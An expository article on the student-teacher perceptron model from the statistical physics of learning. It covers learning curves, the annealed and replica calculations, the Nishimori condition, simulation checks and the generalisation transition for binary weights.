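# The student-teacher framework for perceptron learning, and what its assumption of linear separability leaves unexplained

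## The model: one perceptron learning from another

The student-teacher framework is a mathematical model of learning from examples. One neural network, the teacher, has fixed weights and assigns a label to every possible input. A second network, the student, has adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets using a limited number of inputs labeled by the teacher. Because theorists know the teacher exactly, they can calculate how often the student will mislabel a new input and how that error rate falls as the number of examples grows. A graph of the error rate against the number of examples is called a learning curve.

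Physicists derived the first curves of this kind around 1990, using methods from the theory of disordered magnets. In the simplest case, both networks are perceptrons, the oldest and smallest kind of neural classifier. The standard textbook, Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, compares the perceptron to the hydrogen atom in physics because it is the one system that theorists can solve in full, and they test their methods on it before moving to larger networks.

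### Perceptrons and linear separability

A perceptron takes N numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum:

output = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N) = sign(w·x)

The N weights form a vector w. The inputs for which w·x is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it (a line in the plane, a plane in ordinary space). The weight vector is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points towards the side where the output is +1. Multiplying w by any positive number leaves the outputs unchanged, so only its direction matters, and theorists usually fix its length by requiring w·w = N. The hyperplane passes through the origin. A threshold, or equivalently an extra input that always equals 1, would shift it away from there, but the basic model leaves the threshold out.

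A rule that labels every possible input is linearly separable if a single hyperplane can reproduce all its labels. Some of these rules look harder than they are, such as Engel and Van den Broeck's example of comparing two ten-digit binary numbers, with the twenty digits coded as +1 or −1. A perceptron can decide which number is larger by giving the digits of the first the weights 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, and the digits of the second the same weights with a minus sign.

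Other rules look simple, but a perceptron cannot represent them. The usual example is XOR, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose true and false are coded as +1 and −1, and the perceptron outputs the sign of its weighted inputs plus a threshold term b. This sum would have to be positive for the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding the two sums cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. The sum would also have to be negative for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two sums again leaves 2b, so b must be negative. Since b cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights and threshold can produce XOR.

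A *sample* is linearly separable if some hyperplane divides its finite set of labelled examples without error. This condition is weaker than requiring the rule itself to be linearly separable. Every sample from a linearly separable rule is separable, but a separable sample can also come from a rule that is not. For example, any three of the four XOR cases form a linearly separable sample, although XOR is not linearly separable. If P examples have linearly independent input vectors, some perceptron fits them under any labels, including labels from coin tosses. Random input vectors are almost always linearly independent when P is no larger than N. A perfect fit to a small data set in many dimensions is therefore very poor evidence that the rule is linearly separable.

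### Teacher, student and examples

In the basic model, the teacher is a perceptron with weight vector w*, and the correct label of an input x is sign(w*·x). The rule is linearly separable because a perceptron defines it. The training set consists of P inputs with their correct labels. The inputs are random and independent of one another, and each has N independent components with mean zero and variance one. Some theorists use Gaussian components and others use components that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, but for large N the choice usually makes no difference. The student is a second perceptron, with weight vector w, and its only information about the teacher comes from the P examples.

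The generalisation error is the probability that the student mislabels a new input from the same distribution. The training error is the fraction of the P training examples that the student mislabels, and it can be zero while the generalisation error is still large.

Engel and Van den Broeck ran the number-comparison task as an experiment of this kind. They trained a perceptron on randomly chosen pairs of numbers, changing the weights after each mistake until it made none on the training set, and averaged the results over 1,000 training sets. The error starts at 50%, the rate for guessing, and is small after a few hundred examples, even though there are about a million possible inputs. The weights on the leading digits settle first, and a perceptron with the right weights on the first three digits of each number answers 15 out of 16 inputs correctly. The last digits rarely decide which number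 is larger, so few examples help correct their weights, and the error falls slowly toward the end.

The model makes the strong assumption that inputs are random and structureless, and it is not obvious whether this learning problem is harder or easier than a real one. Real classes often form clusters, and the sparse region between them suggests where the boundary should go. Structureless inputs give no such hint. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, calls this a worst case in a sense, because the labels are then the only source of information about the rule. In another respect the problem is easier, since the labels contain no mistakes and a perfect student always exists.

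### From an angle to an error rate

For two perceptrons, the generalisation error depends only on the overlap r, the cosine of the angle θ between the student's and the teacher's weight vectors. When both vectors have the standard length, r = w·w*/N. The two networks agree on every input when r = 1, and their weight vectors are at right angles when r = 0.

The formula follows from a picture. The two weight vectors span a plane, and only the part of an input that lies in this plane affects either output. Within the plane, each network's hyperplane appears as a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at the angle θ. Student and teacher disagree on inputs that fall between the lines, in either of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the chance of landing in a wedge is its share of the full circle, so the two together have probability 2θ/2π:

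generalisation error = θ/π = arccos(r)/π

Biehl also derives this without the picture. The quantities w·x/√N and w*·x/√N are sums of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem they are jointly Gaussian for large N, with mean zero, variance one and covariance r. The error is the probability that they have opposite signs, and integrating the joint density over that region again gives arccos(r)/π.

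| Overlap r | Angle θ | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% |

A student with an overlap of r = 0.9 still misclassifies about one input in seven. Close to r = 1, the error is approximately √(2(1 − r))/π, so halving it requires cutting 1 − r to a quarter of its value. An error of 1% requires an overlap of about 0.9995.

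The formula has two conditions when applied to an actual network. First, the inputs must not vary more in some directions than in others. If they are Gaussian but correlated, with covariance matrix C, the formula still holds with the cosine replaced by w·Cw* divided by the square root of (w·Cw)(w*·Cw*). Second, if the inputs are ±1, the sum must not depend mainly on a few weights, because the central limit theorem would then not apply. Suppose the teacher has one non-zero weight and copies the first input. A student at r = 0.9, with the rest of its weight spread evenly over the other inputs, then has an error of about 2%, whereas the formula gives 14.4%. The number-comparison rule is an intermediate case because its two leading weights account for three quarters of the squared length of the weight vector, so the formula is at best an approximation there.

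### Why large networks are predictable

The formula converts an overlap into an error, but the overlap itself depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Most of this dependence disappears when N is large, because the overlap is an average over N components and chance fluctuations in such averages shrink roughly as 1/√N. A student with random weights that has seen no examples typically has an error within about seven percentage points of 50% when N = 20, and within about one point when N = 1,000. The calculation is much harder for trained students, but in the standard cases almost every training set of a given size also leads to the same overlap as N grows. A gas has a definite pressure for a similar reason, even though the positions of its molecules are unknown. Physicists call quantities such as r order parameters, because a few of them summarise the state of a system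 with many parts.

For the limit to be informative, the number of examples P has to grow with the number of inputs N. A student with generalisation error ε labels all P random examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^P, which shrinks exponentially in P, while the number of bad students grows exponentially with N. If P stays fixed as N increases, too many bad students still fit the examples and nothing is learned. If P grows much faster than N, almost no error remains to calculate. The two effects balance when P is proportional to N, so the theory holds the ratio α = P/N fixed while both go to infinity, and the learning curve gives the error as a function of α. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and 3,000 examples should have nearly the same error as one with 10,000 inputs and 30,000 examples, because both are at α = 3.

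Most work in learning theory aims for a different kind of answer. The classical approach, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed, gives an upper bound on the error that holds for every input distribution and every target. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues summarise its results in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. If some network in the class matches the target perfectly, then any network that fits the examples has an error of at most order d/P, apart from logarithmic factors. If none does, the error exceeds the best achievable error by at most order √(d/P).

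For a perceptron without a threshold, d equals N, so d/P is 1/α and both theories describe learning in terms of the same ratio. But the bound has to hold for the least favourable input distribution, and it gives no information when there are fewer examples than weights. The physicists' calculation assumes a particular distribution and gives the typical error for any α, including small values. Haussler and colleagues point out that some of the resulting curves have features that the bounds do not show, such as a sudden drop in error at a particular sample size. They also note that the calculation requires knowing the input distribution. Krzakala's lecture slides (2019) describe the physicists' preference for models over worst cases.

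A classical bound is a guarantee, but a loose one is not a good estimate of what a network will actually do. A student-teacher curve is a prediction for one kind of data, so it does not guarantee the same performance on other data sets.

### Where the model came from

The calculation began in 1988, when the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random inputs with random labels a perceptron can store, meaning that some choice of weights reproduces all the labels. She calculated the volume of weight space that satisfies every example and found where it shrinks to zero. For weights that can take any real value, this happens at P = 2N. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) note in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that a perceptron that has stored random labels still has an error of 50% on new inputs, because no rule connects the old labels to the new ones.

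Gardner died that year, at about thirty. *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* (Gardner and Derrida, 1989), which added a teacher, appeared in an issue of the *Journal of Physics A* dedicated to her memory. Its main subject was still storage, but according to *Statistical Physics of Learning a Rule* (Zdeborová, 2018), the second of its models, "Model B", is the student-teacher perceptron. In this model the labels come from a teacher perceptron instead of being chosen at random. This changes the mathematics only slightly, but the volume of suitable weights now never vanishes, however many examples there are, because the teacher's own weights always satisfy all of them. The interesting question becomes how tightly that volume closes around the teacher's weights.

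Others did closely related work, though later authors often credit the framework to this paper alone. Krzakala's slides also list work by Carnevali and Patarnello from 1987 and by Tishby, Levin and Solla from 1989. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) also replaced random labels with those of a "reference perceptron", and already allowed for noise in the examples.

Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby developed this early work into a general theory in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). They treated training as a random process with a temperature, compared approximate calculations of the learning curve with the more exact replica method, and classified the curve's possible shapes. They also found that P must generally grow in proportion to N for the examples to reduce the error by a finite amount.

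The theory had little effect on machine learning at the time. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) attributes this to the field's focus on bounds that hold for any input distribution. The early results rested on the non-rigorous replica method, but mathematicians and physicists have since proved many of them, as Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues recount in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022). The set-up has barely changed. *Improving Generalization by Permutation Routing Across Model Copies* (2026) tests a new training method on a student with 1,000 weights and uses the arccosine formula to convert the student's overlap with the teacher into an error. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) keeps the random inputs and the fixed ratio P/N but replaces the perceptron's sign function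 with a quantum readout.

### The objection

A perceptron teacher can only produce linearly separable rules. Schmid and Murray (2024), in *Dynamics of Supervised and Reinforcement Learning in the Non-Linear Perceptron*, give this as a reason for working outside the framework. Their objection is that the perceptron version can describe only such rules, whereas real tasks seldom follow one. They instead study two overlapping clouds of inputs, one for each label, that no hyperplane can separate without error.

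The first half of the objection is logically true for a noiseless perceptron teacher. The second half is an empirical claim, and Schmid and Murray cite no evidence for it at that point. Its truth depends on whether they mean separability over all possible inputs, which few natural rules are likely to have, or separability of a finite sample, which often holds when the inputs have many dimensions.

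The limit that Schmid and Murray describe applies only to the basic form of the student-teacher framework, in which one perceptron learns from another and every label is correct. The framework also allows the two networks to have different architectures, and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby already treated unrealisable rules in 1992. These are targets that no setting of the student's weights reproduces exactly.

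## Calculating the learning curve of a student that fits every example

Many students can label the same training set perfectly, but they make different numbers of mistakes on new inputs. To calculate a single learning curve, a theorist has to specify which of these students training produces. The simplest choice is the Gibbs student, a weight vector drawn at random from the version space, the set of all weight vectors that label every training example correctly. Its error is typical of perceptrons that fit the training data.

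The calculation below assumes continuous weights of fixed length, w·w = N, so the students are points on a sphere in N dimensions. The teacher is a random point on the same sphere, and its labels contain no mistakes. Weights restricted to +1 and −1 need a separate treatment.

### The Gardner volume

The Gardner volume Z is the size of the version space, measured here as a fraction of the whole sphere. Before any examples arrive, Z = 1. An example with input x and label y rules out every student for which y(w·x) is negative. These students make up half of the sphere, so Z = 1/2 after one example. Every later example makes another cut through the centre of the sphere, and the version space is the region on the correct side of all P cuts. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that an intersection of half-spheres is always convex. The version space is therefore a single connected region, and algorithms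 can find a point in it in polynomial time.

The volume also has a Bayesian meaning. If all directions of the teacher's weight vector are equally likely before training, then afterward all points in the version space are equally likely and all other points are impossible. The Gibbs student is one random draw from this posterior distribution.

A perfect student exists because the teacher's weights fit every example, so Z is never zero and its logarithm is always finite.

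For fixed α, the volume shrinks exponentially with the number of weights N, as Z ≈ exp(Nφ), where φ is negative and depends only on α. The aim is to calculate φ. The same calculation gives the overlap r between the teacher and almost all of the version space, which determines the error.

### Why the logarithm must be averaged

Z depends on the training set, so the calculation must average over training sets. The mean of Z is misleading because Z is a product of many random factors, one for each cut.

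Suppose that each example multiplies the volume by either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The mean factor is 0.5, so the mean volume after 20 examples is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. But a typical sequence contains ten factors of each kind, which gives 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 in 100 billion. The mean is about 27,000 times the typical volume. Most of the mean comes from sequences with about 18 factors of 0.9, and only about one sequence in 5,000 has 18 or more.

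The logarithm avoids this problem because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms stays close to its mean. In the example, the mean of ln Z is 20 × ln 0.3, exactly its typical value. Lucibello and Malatesta suggest a milder version as a computer exercise, with every factor uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The mean factor is 1.5 and the typical one is 1.47, so after 50 factors the mean of the product is 2.6 times its typical value.

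The discrepancy persists in larger networks. Suppose that ln Z has a Gaussian distribution with mean Nφ and variance Nv. Its fluctuations are of order √N, which is negligible next to N when N is large. But the logarithm of the mean of Z is N(φ + v/2), so using it to estimate φ gives a value that is too high by v/2, however large N is. Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, makes a similar argument for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions.

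The names of the two averages come from that field. The average of Z is called "annealed" and suits a material whose disorder keeps rearranging itself during a measurement, while the average of ln Z is called "quenched" and suits disorder that is frozen in place. A training set is frozen, since the student has to fit the examples as they are. The correct quantity is therefore the quenched one, φ = ⟨ln Z⟩/N for large N, where the angle brackets denote an average over training sets.

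### The annealed approximation

The annealed approximation replaces ⟨ln Z⟩ with ln⟨Z⟩, which is always at least as large and takes only a few lines of mathematics to calculate.

The first ingredient is the number of students at each overlap r with the teacher. These students form a smaller sphere, whose radius is √(1 − r²) times that of the full sphere. Their share of all students is therefore about (1 − r²)^(N/2), apart from factors that do not matter for large N. The logarithm of this share, divided by N, is the entropy:

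entropy = ½ ln(1 − r²)

It is highest at r = 0, because in many dimensions almost all random students are nearly at right angles to the teacher, and it falls towards minus infinity as r approaches 1.

The second ingredient is the chance that a student survives. A student with overlap r has error ε = arccos(r)/π, so it labels all P examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^P. Dividing the logarithm of this probability by N gives α ln(1 − ε). Adding the two parts gives the mean volume:

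ln⟨Z⟩/N = maximum over r of [ ½ ln(1 − r²) + α ln(1 − arccos(r)/π) ]

Only the maximum matters, because for large N the students at that value of r outnumber all other survivors by a factor that grows exponentially with N. The balance between the number of students at each r and their chance of surviving is also why P must grow in proportion to N. Haussler and colleagues describe this balance as a competition between entropy and energy.

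Setting the derivative to zero and writing the result in terms of the error gives

tan(πε) = π(1 − ε)/α

For large α the error is small, so the left side is close to πε and the right side to π/α. The annealed error is therefore about 1/α. At α = 20, the full equation gives ε = 4.7%.

This derivation assumes that a perfect student exists. The assumption enters through the survival probability, which rises to 1 as r approaches 1, so more examples can always push the error closer to zero. With random labels, every student survives each example with probability 1/2, whatever its weights, and the mean volume is exactly 2^(−P). This is positive for every P, even though a typical training set beyond Gardner's capacity of P = 2N has no perfect student. The annealed average stays positive because it includes the very rare sets of random labels that a perceptron can fit. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby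 (1992) found that for unrealisable rules the annealed approximation generally fails to predict even the shape of the learning curve.

When there are finitely many possible students, the annealed calculation can provide a guarantee, because the chance that any bad student survives is at most the sum of the bad students' survival probabilities. Haussler and colleagues use this to bound the error of every student that fits the examples. The students considered here have continuous weights, so the sum has infinitely many terms and diverges, and the annealed curve is only an approximation.

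### The replica calculation

The replica method obtains the average of the logarithm from averages of powers:

⟨ln Z⟩ = limit as n → 0 of (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n

The identity holds because Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z), which is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small. In the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.1, one cut gives ⟨Zⁿ⟩ = (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ)/2. At n = 1 this equals the misleading mean, 0.5, but its slope at n = 0 is ln 0.3, the correct average of ln Z.

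For the perceptron, physicists can calculate ⟨Zⁿ⟩ when n is a whole number. They then assume that the resulting formula also holds for fractional n and let n go to zero. This assumption is the part of the method that lacks a general proof. Lucibello and Malatesta divide the calculation into four steps and carry them out for weights of ±1. For continuous weights of fixed length, only the counting of students changes, and geometry makes it shorter.

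For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the probability that n students, chosen independently on the sphere, all fit the same training set. Physicists call these students replicas. For one random input, the weighted sums of the teacher and all n replicas are jointly Gaussian, as they were for one student, and their covariances are the overlaps between the weight vectors. So the probability A that all n replicas agree with the teacher on this input depends only on the overlaps. Since the P examples are independent, the replicas fit all of them with probability A^P. Only the mean and variance of the input components affect the result, which is why Gaussian inputs and ±1 inputs give the same curve.

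The replicas are independent for a given training set, but averaging over training sets correlates them, because a set that one replica fits easily is more likely to be easy for the others to fit.

The calculation now involves the overlap between every pair of replicas a and b, q_ab = w_a·w_b/N, and the overlap of each replica with the teacher, r_a = w_a·w*/N. The fraction of all groups of n students with a given set of overlaps is about D^(N/2), where D is the determinant of the (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrix of overlaps among the teacher and the replicas, with ones on the diagonal. For a single replica, D = 1 − r², as in the annealed calculation.

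The average ⟨Zⁿ⟩ is an integral over all possible overlaps, and each set of overlaps contributes exp(N[½ ln D + α ln A]). For large N, one stationary point of the exponent, called a saddle point, dominates the integral. This reduces an average over N × P random numbers to finding the values of a few overlaps at that point.

**Assume replica symmetry.** The replicas are copies of the same system, so the simplest assumption is that every pair has the same overlap q and that every replica has the same overlap r with the teacher. The determinant is then

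D = (1 − q)^(n−1) × [1 − q + n(q − r²)]

and n can go to zero. The result is that φ is the stationary value, with respect to q and r, of

½ ln(1 − q) + (q − r²)/(2(1 − q)) + 2α E_x[ H(rx/√(q − r²)) × ln H(x√(q/(1 − q))) ]

In this formula, H(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, and E_x is an average over a standard Gaussian variable x. The first two terms count students, and the last measures the effect of the examples.

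The assumption of replica symmetry can fail. Zhong notes that relabelling the replicas changes nothing when n is a whole number, but that the symmetry need not hold when n is extended to other values. It usually breaks down when the set of solutions splits into many separate regions, because two replicas in the same region then overlap more than two in different regions. The version space here is a single convex region, and the assumption gives the correct answer in this problem.

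### Why the two overlaps are equal

Lucibello and Malatesta show that the value of q at the saddle point is the typical overlap between two Gibbs students trained on the same examples, and that r is the typical overlap between one such student and the teacher. In this model, q and r are always equal.

Before the examples arrive, every point on the sphere is equally likely to be the teacher. Every point in the version space would have produced the same labels, so given the examples, the teacher is equally likely to be anywhere in that space. The Gibbs student is also a random point in the version space. A teacher and a student are therefore two independent draws from the same region, just as two students are, and so q = r.

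This is an instance of the Nishimori condition, which physicists first used in the theory of spin glasses. The student's prior, its distribution over weights before it sees any examples, must match the distribution from which the teacher's weights are drawn. The student must also correctly assume how the teacher produces labels. For the inputs used here, the result also holds for any particular teacher, because the inputs and the student's prior have no preferred direction.

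The argument depends on a perfect student more directly than any other part of the derivation does, because it places the teacher inside the version space. If the labels are random, two students that fit the same examples still resemble each other, so q is positive, but there is no teacher to resemble, so r = 0. If the labels come from a teacher that makes mistakes and the student treats them all as correct, the teacher usually lies outside the version space, so q and r differ and both have to be calculated.

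### The exact curve

With q = r, the expression for φ simplifies to

φ = ½ ln(1 − r) + r/2 + 2α E_x[ H(kx) ln H(kx) ], with k = √(r/(1 − r))

Setting its derivative with respect to r to zero, and simplifying, gives the final equation for the Gibbs student:

r/√(1 − r) = (α/π) × I(r), where I(r) = E_t[ exp(−rt²/2) / H(t√r) ]

and t is again a standard Gaussian variable.

The equation is easier to use in reverse than to solve iteratively for each α. One can choose a value of r, calculate I(r) by numerical integration, and then compute the matching α = πr/(I(r)√(1 − r)). The integral rises only from 2 at r = 0 to about 2.264 at r = 1, so a pocket calculator is enough for a good estimate.

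For example, r = 0.9952 gives I(r) = 2.263 and α = 19.9. At α = 20, the angle between student and teacher is therefore about 5.6°, and the error is 5.6/180 = 3.1%. The annealed approximation gives an angle of 8.5° and an error of 4.7%.

| Examples per weight, α | Annealed error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 33.8% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 3.1% |

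The two curves start with the same slope, because both give r ≈ 2α/π when α is small. For large α, I(r) approaches 2.264 and the final equation gives √(1 − r) ≈ π/(2.264α). Inserting this into the small-angle formula for the error, √(2(1 − r))/π, gives

ε ≈ √2/(2.264α) ≈ 0.625/α

This agrees with the constant quoted in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, by Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon. The annealed approximation has the correct power of α but overestimates the error by a factor of 1.6. A Gibbs student with 1,000 inputs needs about 62,000 examples to reach an error of 1%, while the annealed formula gives about 99,000.

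The discrepancy arises for the same reason as in the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.1. A new example removes the students that mislabel it, so on average it removes a share of the version space equal to the Gibbs student's error, which is 3.1% at α = 20. If every example removed exactly this share, ln Z would fall by 0.032 each time. It falls by 0.050 on average because the cuts are very uneven. Most examples remove almost nothing, while a few remove a large part of what is left. The annealed average gives too much weight to training sets whose examples happened to make few large cuts. Their version spaces are unusually big and extend further from the teacher, so the predicted error is too high.

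### Checking the curve by simulation

Simulations can test both the algebra and the assumption that N is effectively infinite. Engel and Van den Broeck plot simulated errors for the number-comparison task on the same graph as the annealed and quenched curves. But that task has only 20 inputs, and a few weights dominate the teacher. A random teacher with a few hundred weights provides a cleaner test.

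The difficult part is drawing a random point from the version space. Guessing is impractical because at α = 20, φ is about −3.17, so with 100 weights fewer than one random student in 10¹⁰⁰ would fit all 2,000 examples. Standard training algorithms do find a perfect student, but they do not choose it at random, so its error may follow a different learning curve.

Berg and Engel (1997), in *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns*, propose a simple remedy, which they call the randomized perceptron algorithm. A simulation of the unbiased case at α = 5 could use it as follows:

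1. Draw a random teacher with N = 200 weights and P = 1,000 random inputs, and label the inputs with the teacher.
2. Start the student with all weights at zero and go through the examples repeatedly. If the student labels an example correctly, leave the weights alone. If not, add the input multiplied by its correct label, plus a vector of Gaussian noise.
3. Stop when the student makes no mistakes on the training set. Calculate its overlap with the teacher, and convert the overlap into an error with ε = arccos(r)/π.
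4. Repeat this for 200 training sets and average the errors. The result should be close to 11.8%.

Without the noise, step 2 is the ordinary perceptron learning rule. Berg and Engel gave the noise a standard deviation 2.4 times the size of the correction, and found that varying this ratio between 1 and 5 did not strongly affect the results. Their simulations, with N = 200 and 200 sets of inputs, agreed very well with the theory except when one label was much more common than the other, a case in which the network's finite size matters more.

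The randomized rule is a practical shortcut that isn't guaranteed to sample the version space evenly. A random walk inside the version space is slower but samples evenly in the long run. One such walk repeatedly picks a random great circle through the current student, finds the arc on which all the examples remain correctly labelled, and moves to a random point on that arc.

The Nishimori condition can be used to test whether such a walk has run for long enough. The teacher is a random point in the version space, so a simulation can start one walk from the teacher and another from a student found by the perceptron rule. Once neither walk depends on its starting point, their overlap with each other and the overlap of each with the teacher should all be equal, apart from chance fluctuations.

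Even a perfect simulation will differ slightly from the theory because N is finite. Buhot and colleagues measured this difference for a related student, the one at the centre of mass of the version space. Its overlap with the teacher is the square root of the Gibbs student's overlap, so measuring it tests the same equation. They used seven values of α between 1 and 14, at least seven network sizes for each α, and between 500 and 20,000 training sets for each combination of α and size.

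At fixed α, the mean error was linear in 1/N, and extrapolating it to infinite N gave the theoretical value. The finite networks had slightly lower errors than the theory predicts. The variance in error between training sets was also linear in 1/N and extrapolated to zero. This supports the assumption behind the calculation that almost all large training sets of the same relative size lead to the same error.

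The standard deviation of the error across training sets therefore shrinks only as 1/√N. It exceeds the shift in the mean once N is large enough, so an individual network can easily do worse than the theoretical curve even though the average network does better. This makes a single training run a poor test of the theory. A better test is to average the error over many training sets at each of several values of N, plot the mean against 1/N and extend the line to 1/N = 0.

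Buhot and colleagues attribute the lower error of small networks to the limited number of possible inputs. With ±1 components there are only 2^N inputs, so a training set of αN examples covers a larger fraction of them when N is small. They expect the same effect for other learning rules. But the fraction covered shrinks exponentially with N, while the measured correction shrinks only as 1/N, so this explanation cannot account for the size of the effect in larger networks. They also observe that the corrections behave differently below and above α ≈ 2, and leave the theory as an open problem.

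### What mathematicians have proved

Haussler and colleagues avoided the replica method because it exchanges the order of two limits without a rigorous argument. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, give the method's reputation as "non-rigorous" as one reason machine learning theorists mostly ignored the statistical mechanics approach.

Several of the formulas now have proofs that do not use replicas. *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (Camilli, Contucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for storing random labels with continuous weights. For learning from a teacher, the central result is a 2019 proof by Jean Barbier and colleagues. It covers a broad class of one-layer models in the Bayes-optimal setting, where the student knows everything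 about how the data arose except the teacher's weights. The Gibbs student in this section belongs to that class. Its weights have a fixed length, while the theorem uses independent random weights, but independent Gaussian weights give the same curve because only their direction affects the labels.

Such proofs use adaptive interpolation, which connects the real model to a much simpler one through a continuous series of intermediate models and tracks how the average of ln Z changes along the way. To control this change, the proof has to show that the overlaps take definite values when N is large. In the Bayes-optimal setting, this follows from the Nishimori condition and related conditions. The Nishimori condition also reduces two unknown overlaps to one in the physicists' calculation.

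The mathematics is less complete outside this matched setting. Camilli and colleagues study a perceptron that learns to tell apart two Gaussian clouds of inputs, so its assumptions do not match the source of the data. Without the Nishimori condition, they use convexity to prove a lower and an upper bound on the average of ln Z. The bounds contain the same formula and differ only in the order of maximising over one variable and minimising over another. When the order makes no difference, the bounds coincide and the formula is exact.

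They could not prove this under sufficiently general conditions, but they give numerical evidence for several settings of the model with common loss functions. Their theorem also requires a smooth penalty for mistakes, so it does not directly cover a student that must fit every example. Exact results exist for other mismatched problems, including many in which training minimises a convex loss, but each holds only under its own conditions.

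The Gibbs student with a matching teacher is therefore the safest case for calculating a learning curve. If the student's assumptions differ from how the data were generated, the replica calculation may still be correct, but it needs support from either a theorem for that model or a comparison with simulations.

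## Calculating it when weights can only be plus or minus one

If every weight in the teacher and the student must be +1 or −1, there are 2^N possible students instead of a continuous sphere of them. With continuous weights, the Gibbs student's error declines smoothly and never quite reaches zero. Now it declines to about 26% at α = 1.245 and then drops abruptly to zero, because beyond that point only the student identical to the teacher fits a typical training set.

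Gardner and Derrida considered binary weights in 1989. Géza Györgyi described the jump in 1990 as a first-order transition, an abrupt change between two states that can coexist, like water and ice. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found the jump by calculation and simulation in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990). For training sets of intermediate size, they found that perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable state, in which a student can remain stuck although a better state exists.

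### Why the overlap jumps

The curve still depends on how many students there are at each overlap r and how likely each is to fit the examples. Only the first part changes. A binary student with overlap r differs from the teacher in a fraction (1 − r)/2 of its weights, and counting the ways to choose those weights gives

entropy = −½(1 + r) ln[½(1 + r)] − ½(1 − r) ln[½(1 − r)]

This expression replaces the ½ ln(1 − r²) of the continuous case and falls from ln 2 at r = 0 to zero at r = 1, where the only student left is identical to the teacher.

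When N = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁸² students with 150 wrong weights, each with an overlap of 0.7 and an error of 25%. At α = 1, each has a chance of about 10⁻¹²⁷ of fitting all the examples, so on average about 10⁵⁵ of them do. At α = 1.5, the chance is 10⁻¹⁹⁰, so almost certainly none of them fit all the examples.

By then, the examples have already ruled out students very close to the teacher. A student with a single wrong weight has an error of 2%, so at α = 1 its chance of fitting all 1,000 examples is about one in 700 million, and there are only 1,000 such students. In general, changing a small fraction δ of the weights produces an error of about 2√δ/π, while the entropy is only about δ ln(1/δ). When δ is small enough, the error is much larger than the entropy, so for any positive α there is a zone around the teacher that contains no other students.

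The only students that still fit the examples are therefore the teacher itself and a huge group some distance away. Adding examples shrinks this group and moves it somewhat closer to the teacher, but the group disappears before it gets there. With continuous weights there is no such gap, because some students are always close enough to the teacher to fit the examples, and the typical student that fits can approach the teacher gradually.

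### Calculating the two thresholds

The annealed approximation adds α ln(1 − arccos(r)/π) to the new entropy and takes the maximum over r. Excluding the teacher itself, at r = 1, this maximum reaches zero at α = 1.448, where r = 0.70. Lyuu and Rivin confirmed this threshold in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proving that the average number of wrong students that fit grows exponentially with N up to α = 1.44797 and shrinks towards zero above it. Baum and Lyuu had already proved in 1991, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, that the teacher is almost certainly the only solution at α = 2.0821.

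But the average again overstates how many students fit a typical training set. For N = 1,000 and α = 1, the average is roughly 10⁶⁸, while the typical number is roughly 10⁴⁶. With a typical training set, the students that fit also run out at a smaller α.

To find it, Lucibello and Malatesta carry out the replica calculation with the new entropy. The overlaps q and r are again equal. The logarithm of the typical number of survivors, divided by N, is

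φ = E_x[ln(2 cosh(x√s + s))] − ½s(1 + r) + 2α E_x[H(kx) ln H(kx)], with k = √(r/(1 − r))

where s is an auxiliary variable that the calculation introduces. Setting the derivatives with respect to r and s to zero gives two equations:

r = E_x[tanh(x√s + s)] and α = πs√(1 − r)/I(r)

I(r) is the same integral as for continuous weights. The easiest way to trace the curve is to choose a value of s, calculate r from the first equation and α from the second, and substitute all three into φ.

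| s | Overlap r | Error | α | Typical number of wrong students that fit, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.56 | 31% | 1.00 | about 10⁴⁶ |
| 1.57 | 0.69 | 26% | 1.245 | φ reaches zero |
| 2.0 | 0.77 | 22% | 1.37 | none |
| 3.3 | 0.90 | 15% | 1.492 | none |
| 3.5 | 0.91 | 14% | 1.489 | none |

At α = 1.245, φ reaches zero while about 15% of the typical survivor's weights are still wrong. A negative φ would mean fewer than one student, so the rows below this point don't describe any students that fit the data. The correct solution there is r = 1, the teacher. Some papers put the threshold at 1.249, including Barbier and colleagues' *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), but solving the equations above gives 1.245.

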